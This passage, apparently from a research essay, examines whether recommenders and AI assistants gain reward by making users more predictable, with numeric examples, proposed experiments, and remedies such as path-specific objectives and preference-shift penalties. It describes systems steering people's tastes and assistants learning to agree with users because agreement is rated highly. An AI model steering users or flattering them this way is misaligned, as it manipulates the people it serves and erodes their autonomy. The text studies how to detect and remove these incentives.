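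Longer-term evidence points in a similar direction. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

These data give little support to the claim that extreme people are easier to predict. Across the four groups of liberals and conservatives, people chose videos from their own side only 4.1 to 5.3 percentage points more often than chance. With a balanced list, always guessing that they would pick their own side would be right about 55% of the time. If news and sport stood for the two sides, a site that showed one item at a time would lose 0.36 clicks a visit to uncertainty about such a viewer, compared with 0.4 at even odds.

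That is not a fair test of real extremists, though. Liu and colleagues classed people as liberal or conservative if their views fell in the outer thirds of the sample, so most of them probably held fairly ordinary opinions. Participants also had to judge each video by its title screen, and in a separate experiment people could tell a video's political side only somewhat better than chance. The participants' preferences may therefore have been stronger than their choices suggest.

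Liu and colleagues review earlier research which found that viewers of extreme channels tend to subscribe to them. A subscriber's next view is presumably easy to guess, but that would also be true of subscribers to a cookery channel. To find out whether extremity itself makes people more predictable, researchers would need to compare extreme and moderate people with equally strong habits and equally long viewing histories. They would also need to look at everything each person watches, because someone with rigid political tastes may have unpredictable tastes in music and sport.

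### Assistants that remember their users

A conversational assistant faces less uncertainty than a feed, because people tell it what they want. Suppose a user wants a short answer half the time and a detailed one otherwise, and approves of the right kind with probability 0.9 and the wrong kind with probability 0.1. An assistant that guesses gets 0.4 fewer approvals per request than one that knows which kind the user wants, the same loss as the news site. But an assistant can ask. If the question annoys people enough to lower average approval by 0.05, asking averages 0.85 approvals per request, and making the user perfectly predictable would add only 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, that gain adds up to 0.45 approvals, compared with 3.6 for the site, which cannot ask.

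Memory reduces the incentive further for people with settled tastes, since one answer can serve for many later requests. It could also narrow people's tastes without any planning. If the assistant remembers that someone once preferred short answers and never offers a long one again, the person may never find out that they would now like more detail. The evidence on choice that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that early choices could become lasting ones.

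Training on approval can also change people without any investment in future reward. Companies commonly train assistants on ratings of individual replies. If the reward ends with the reply, an assistant gains nothing in training from making next month's requests easier to predict. It can still learn to agree with people because they rate agreement highly, and users who hear mostly agreement may become surer of what they already think. A reward based on whether people return over several months would also give the assistant credit for slow changes in users.

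The "lock-in hypothesis" describes a wider feedback loop. Language models learn common beliefs and writing styles from people's text. Users read and reuse what the models produce, and developers train new models on text that includes this reused output. Each round could make already common opinions and styles more common, and mistaken beliefs harder to correct.

The loop would mainly make people more alike, and it could run even if every model in it were myopic. It would also make text easier to predict, and language models learn to predict text in the first stage of their training. But that training reduces errors on existing text, so it does not reward a model for making future text more predictable, just as retraining gave the news site no incentive to exaggerate its forecasts. Developers would create that incentive if they chose between models by how well each predicted what its own users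 wrote later.

If users' messages became less varied soon after a company released a new model, that would fit the lock-in hypothesis. But the release might also have attracted many new users with similar tasks, or people might have learned which requests the model handles well. Following the same people over time would rule out the first of these explanations. Asking them to write or argue without the assistant would help test the second, since learning how to use a tool should not change what people do without it. Even a lasting change in unaided writing would show only that the assistant had influenced people, not that its training had rewarded it for doing so.

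### An experiment that could detect the strategy

To detect planned investment on a live platform, a company would have to vary how far ahead its system optimizes reward. It could randomly assign people to a long-horizon or a myopic recommender with the same design and reward signals. Each recommender would have to learn only from its own group's data, because with a shared model, data from one group would affect the other's recommendations. After several months, both groups would spend a few weeks on the free-choice test described earlier, with the catalogue in random order.

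The company would then train a new prediction model on each group's choices from those weeks. The new model would not use anything the old systems had learned, so any difference in accuracy between groups would have to come from the people. Different explanations predict different results for this comparison.

| What the long-horizon system did | Expected difference from the myopic group |
|---|---|
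| Learned its users' tastes better | Higher reward during the experiment, but equally predictable free choices |
| Made people more predictable | More predictable free choices, even for the new model |
| Made people easier to please | More clicks even when people state what they want in advance |
| Drove away people who are hard to predict | More predictable users, but also more departures |

Both recommenders might narrow people's tastes equally as a side effect. The company could detect this by adding a third group that gets no personalized recommendations. To account for people who leave, it would have to follow up everyone it originally assigned, for instance by paying former users to make a set of choices.

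An early dip in reward followed by a rise would support the investment idea, but the lack of a dip would not refute it, because steering users can sacrifice almost no reward. A better check, as before, is to retrain the long-horizon system with users' stated wants as an input and see whether the extra steadiness disappears in a new group of users.

The company would need about 39,000 people in each group, which is not an unusual number, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in how often the new model guesses correctly, even if it used only one choice from each person. Running the experiment for long enough would be harder, because a lasting change in taste could take much longer to show than the six weeks after which the effect on the variety of topics was still growing in Google's experiment.

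## When is being made predictable a harm, and what would remove the incentive?

An experiment could show that a recommender had made people more predictable without showing that it had made them worse off. People often make themselves more predictable through habits, skills and promises that few would call harmful. A new vegetarian stops ordering steak, an experienced nurse reaches for the right drug without hesitating, and a parent who has promised a nightly bedtime story reads one every evening.

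Two readers of a site used to follow both news and sport and now read only news. One is standing for the local council and decided to concentrate on politics. The other gradually stopped reading sport over several months as a recommender showed less and less of it. Their click records are identical, and the site earns the same from both. If the recommender wronged the second reader, the wrong must lie in something the records don't show.

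### What could make the change wrong

Being made predictable may be a harm when the change serves someone else's purposes. Cohen (2013), in *What Privacy Is For*, argues that companies and governments use data about people to keep adjusting what those people see. She calls this process modulation, and its aim is to produce "tractable, predictable citizen-consumers" whose choices follow profitable paths. It works with people's existing inclinations, and they take part willingly in return for discounts and convenience.

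A change isn't wrong just because someone else profits from it. A piano teacher earns more from a pupil who develops a steady habit of practising. But the teacher's income depends at least roughly on whether the pupil learns to play, while a recommender gains as much from a more predictable reader whether the change is good or bad for the reader. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites the economist Richard Thaler's word "sludge" for techniques that put the influencer's interests ahead of the target's.

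Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, consider objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and find each more convincing as a criticism of social structures than of single interactions. A shift from 50–50 to 55–45 hardly matters to one reader, but the same shift across millions of readers would give a company considerable power over what the public pays attention to.

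A second objection is that the change bypasses the person's judgment. Franklin and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who regards influence as manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also use Colburn's criterion of covert influence, which permits learning and deliberate self-improvement but rules out hidden manipulation. The change in the council candidate passes both tests, but the change in the drifting reader probably fails them.

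Applied strictly, however, this objection would rule out too much, because people acquire many of their tastes in childhood without reflecting on them. Franklin and colleagues suggest also considering people's preferences about how their preferences change. A reader might be happy to pick up a friend's enthusiasm for cycling but object to a company shaping their interests to make its forecasts easier.

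The third objection is that the change closes off things the person might have come to value. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, develops this objection as an alternative to the common claim that feeds and targeted adverts take control of people's attention. White doubts that claim partly because people learn to ignore adverts. The click rate on banner adverts has fallen from 44% when they first appeared in 1994 to below 1% now.

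White builds instead on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple measure replaces a richer value. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about steps. The new value then guides their attention. They can still look elsewhere but no longer want to, so they stop noticing experiences that might reveal what the measure leaves out. White calls this value collapse.

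The evidence for value collapse is weak. White cites a 2011 experiment in which people learned to associate a colour with money, and the colour later slowed them down in visual searches where it was irrelevant. This shows that a colour associated with past rewards attracts attention, but not that people stop looking for anything new. In Google's experiment, users took up new topics once the recommender gave more credit for them, so many people evidently remain open to change. White also cites simulations by Carroll and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans as showing that recommenders can manipulate users' values, but neither study involved real people.

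Cohen gives a broader reason to care about closing off possibilities. She argues that people develop partly through play and unexpected encounters, and that privacy gives them room for both. She also argues that democracy needs citizens who are uncomfortable enough to want improvements, while modulation keeps adjusting the information around them to their comfort.

Only this last objection is about predictability itself. A company could serve its own ends or bypass people's judgment just as well by making them more erratic or easier to please.

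### When settled tastes are good

Settled tastes can also be good for a person. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people hold lasting commitments to acting in line with their sense of who they are. As people age, they tend to give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships. Some economic models treat temptation as a burden, so a person can be better off with fewer options. For example, a former gambler who blocks betting adverts deliberately closes off a possible future and becomes more predictable.

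This justifies steady commitments, but not necessarily predictable clicks. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often keep a goal while switching between ways of reaching it. Someone committed to cooking well for their family may try a new cuisine every week. A recommender could gain by narrowing them to one cuisine, even if their commitment stayed the same.

Repetition can also make it hard for people to change. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people persist with failing plans because they have already invested in them. It therefore matters whether someone with settled tastes would still respond to a good reason to change. The council candidate, for example, can go back to reading about sport if she loses the election. The case for harm is strongest when a person has become less willing or able to reconsider, through a process they would reject if they understood it.

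### Learning more and asking

A company can weaken the incentive without settling these questions, because Russell's argument fails if any of its premises is false. Better learning weakens the premise that reward depends on guessing what a person wants, but it recovers only the reward that a system loses through ignorance. The system still loses reward when the person's wants vary unpredictably.

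With the reader whose taste flips on one visit in ten, a system that learns still loses 0.08 clicks per visit. If steering that reader would lose the system 2 clicks, steering is worthwhile only at a discount factor above 0.96, compared with 0.83 in the original example. Better learning therefore removes the incentive for many systems, but not for those that give future clicks the most weight.

Asking readers what they want today can also remove the remaining loss, if they know. An and colleagues suggest choosing the question based on what information the assistant lacks. A home assistant might ask whether someone usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun or, if it already has that information, whether they are working at a screen right now. Users could limit the number of questions.

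A site can also avoid guessing by showing news and sport together. The reader who switches at random and the reader who always wants news then each click 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 time per visit on average, so the site gains nothing by turning one into the other. But this takes up a second place on the screen, and it doesn't work for a catalogue of millions of items.

Privacy rules could increase a site's incentive to make people predictable, whereas better learning could reduce it. With less data, a site loses more reward to uncertainty about people with settled tastes, so it has more to gain by steering them. But it would also have more trouble discovering which recommendations change people, so the net effect on the incentive is unclear. Privacy may still be worth protecting for Cohen's reasons.

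### Shortening the horizon

A myopic system ignores later reward, so it has no incentive to invest in making people more predictable. It can still push users as a side effect, as the myopic recommender did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, though less strongly than the non-myopic one. A myopic system also cannot plan in ways that users would welcome, such as pausing a topic before they get bored. This is one reason *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* objects to "artificially stifling" capable systems.

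Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. Myopia only hides the incentive, because steering people would still raise later reward, which a myopic learner ignores. A change in training, such as keeping the copies of a learner that perform best, can reveal the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of an environment, to prevent this kind of investment. On a platform, ten recommenders could rotate among ten groups of users, switching groups after every visit. If a recommender gave up clicks to make one group more predictable, the next recommender to serve that group would get the benefit. The first would then perform worse than the others, so selection would tend to remove it.

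The method had little effect on the simulated news site, and it sometimes failed even in the simple tests. With only ten learners and selection after every step, learners still chose the investing action up to 20% of the time.

Rotation would also be a weak defence against a system that plans far ahead, which is not what Krueger and colleagues designed it for. With ten groups, a recommender returns to the same group on every tenth visit. If the change in taste lasts, its later gain is worth

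0.4 × g¹⁰/(1 − g¹⁰).

That is 0.2 clicks at g = 0.9 and 3.8 clicks at g = 0.99, compared with the 2 clicks the change would lose. With a hundred groups, the value at g = 0.99 drops to 0.2 clicks. Even then, rotation only removes the advantage a recommender has over others in its set. If a company compared two complete sets, each with its own users, the set that steered people could still score higher.

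### Taking away the credit for changing people

In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a more selective remedy called path-specific objectives. The system can still plan ahead, but it gets no credit for reward it gains by changing a protected, or "delicate", part of the world.

A recommendation can affect later clicks through several causal routes. Showing the first episode of a series makes the second worth showing, while showing only news may change what the reader wants. The designers map these routes, mark the reader's preferences as delicate, and train the system only on effects of its actions that don't pass through those preferences. To calculate those effects, they assume that preferences develop as they would under some default policy, whatever the system does.

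In the original example, the calculation would assume that the reader still wants news and sport equally often on later visits. The later gain would then disappear at any discount factor, leaving only the loss of 2 clicks. The system could still plan when to show the episodes of a series.

The resulting system has no incentive to change people or to avoid changing them. A news-only feed earns as much reward from this reader as a mixed one, so the system isn't penalized for narrowing the reader's taste by accident.

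The method also depends on an accurate causal map. If the designers protect preferences but forget habits or beliefs, the system can still increase its reward by changing those. They also have to decide whether learning that a channel exists counts as a change of preference.

### Penalizing changes

Carroll and colleagues keep the long horizon but try to make the reward account for changes in users' tastes, so that the system no longer gets more reward by causing them. The reward for their penalized recommender values the items users choose by their current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random feeds, all weighted equally.

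| Tastes used to value the items | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, penalized | Myopic, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| Users' initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| Tastes users would have developed with random feeds | −1.09 | 4.57 | 3.10 |

The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The myopic system achieved 5.71 with no penalty, so a company that adopted the penalty would give up more engagement than it had gained by planning ahead. The value of the chosen items, judged by users' initial tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21.

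Training the system doesn't require a perfect model of how people change. Carroll and colleagues also trained a penalized recommender on a user model learned from past records, then tested it on the original simulated users. It scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures, close to the scores from training on those users directly. A company could do the same with its own records, although real people may be much harder to model.

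These results show that training can greatly reduce changes that designers specify in advance, but not that the users are better off, because Carroll and colleagues judge the recommender by the same three measures they trained it on.

### The trap of keeping people fixed

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing any departure from initial preferences creates a new problem, because it rewards a system for keeping people as they are. Suppose a user's taste would naturally drift from 130 to 80 degrees on the simulation's circle. An item that perfectly matches the new taste is worth only 0.64 by the old one. A system that prevents the drift can keep offering items worth 1 by the old taste, a gain of 0.36 per choice.

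Keeping people's tastes from changing also makes them predictable. In the earlier model of drifting taste, the system's uncertainty shrinks toward zero if the person stops changing. The penalty and the reward for clicks would then both favour preventing drift. Such a system might preserve the variety in someone's existing tastes, but it would still keep them from coming to value new things.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people should be free to change in response to good arguments or evidence.

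Carroll and colleagues add the comparison with random feeds to account for natural changes in preferences. Ideally, they would compare users with people who had access to all content, could process it and had full control over how their preferences developed, but nobody can collect data on such people. A random feed is only a partial substitute, but it does remove the recommender's choices.

- *A random feed still influences people.* If 90% of a catalogue is news, a random feed will be mostly news too, and the "natural" taste may simply reflect what the company stocks.
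- *People without a recommender don't choose at random.* They search, ask friends and return to what they know.
- *Some good changes look suspicious.* A recommender that helped someone discover a lasting love of opera would incur a penalty if a random feed would rarely have shown them any.
- *Some natural changes are bad.* Kanwal and Tran point out that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

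They suggest choosing a baseline that fits the setting, such as the influence of a human tutor for an educational system. This makes the comparison more sensible, but someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable.

### Preserving the capacity to change

Designers could try to protect people's ability to revise their preferences instead of choosing the right preferences for them. Kanwal and Tran propose several constraints of this kind in *Constructive Alignment*, but they leave the measures and limits open. How these are specified largely determines whether the constraints would prevent a system from making people predictable.

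*Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. At each step, designers compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline. They cap both the gap at each step and the total gap over time.

As written, this constraint can miss the change Russell describes. Suppose news scores 0, sports scores 1, and a reader wants each half the time. A system that is equally likely to turn this reader into a pure news reader or a pure sports reader leaves the expected preference at 0.5, so the measured influence is zero even though the reader becomes completely predictable either way. To catch this, designers would have to measure each possible outcome's distance from the baseline before averaging.

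Nobody can observe what one person would have become under a different system, but researchers can compare groups using the randomized free-choice test described earlier. They would have to measure the variety and predictability of each person's choices first, then average those measurements within each group.

*Reflective endorsement* requires that people, looking back, do not strongly reject what happened to them. A company could measure this by telling users how their feed had changed, showing them what they would otherwise have seen, and asking whether they would have preferred it. But the people answering have already been changed, so a recommender that turned someone into a conspiracy believer might get that person's enthusiastic endorsement.

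A stricter version would ask people before they use the system which kinds of influence they accept (what Franklin and colleagues mean by preferences about preference change), then ask them afterwards to judge the result. Approval at both points would be better evidence than approval at the end alone, though people cannot anticipate every interest they might be glad to acquire.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires a system to protect people's future options when it is unsure what they want. Researchers often measure empowerment by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If someone can reliably switch a feed to any of four subjects, their choice carries up to 2 bits, but it carries none if the feed shows news whatever they choose.

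But this protection gets weaker as the system becomes more confident. A system that narrowed a person's tastes would become less uncertain about them and so loosen the constraint meant to stop it. Designers could avoid this by guaranteeing a minimum level of control that does not depend on the system's confidence.

Control over a feed also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. In White's account of value collapse, people can look elsewhere but have lost the motivation, so a measure of their available options could stay at 2 bits even if they only ever choose the news. Kanwal and Tran accept that empowerment has to account for people's beliefs and preferences as well as their external options.

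Researchers could test whether a recommender reduces people's willingness to try new things by randomly assigning them to different recommenders for months. They could then give everyone the same good introduction to an unfamiliar subject, away from the platform, and record who tries it and who returns to it a month later. A single refusal would show little, because some people are content with what they already like. But if one recommender's users were consistently less likely to try the subject than another's, that recommender would have made them less open to change, even if every option was still available to them.
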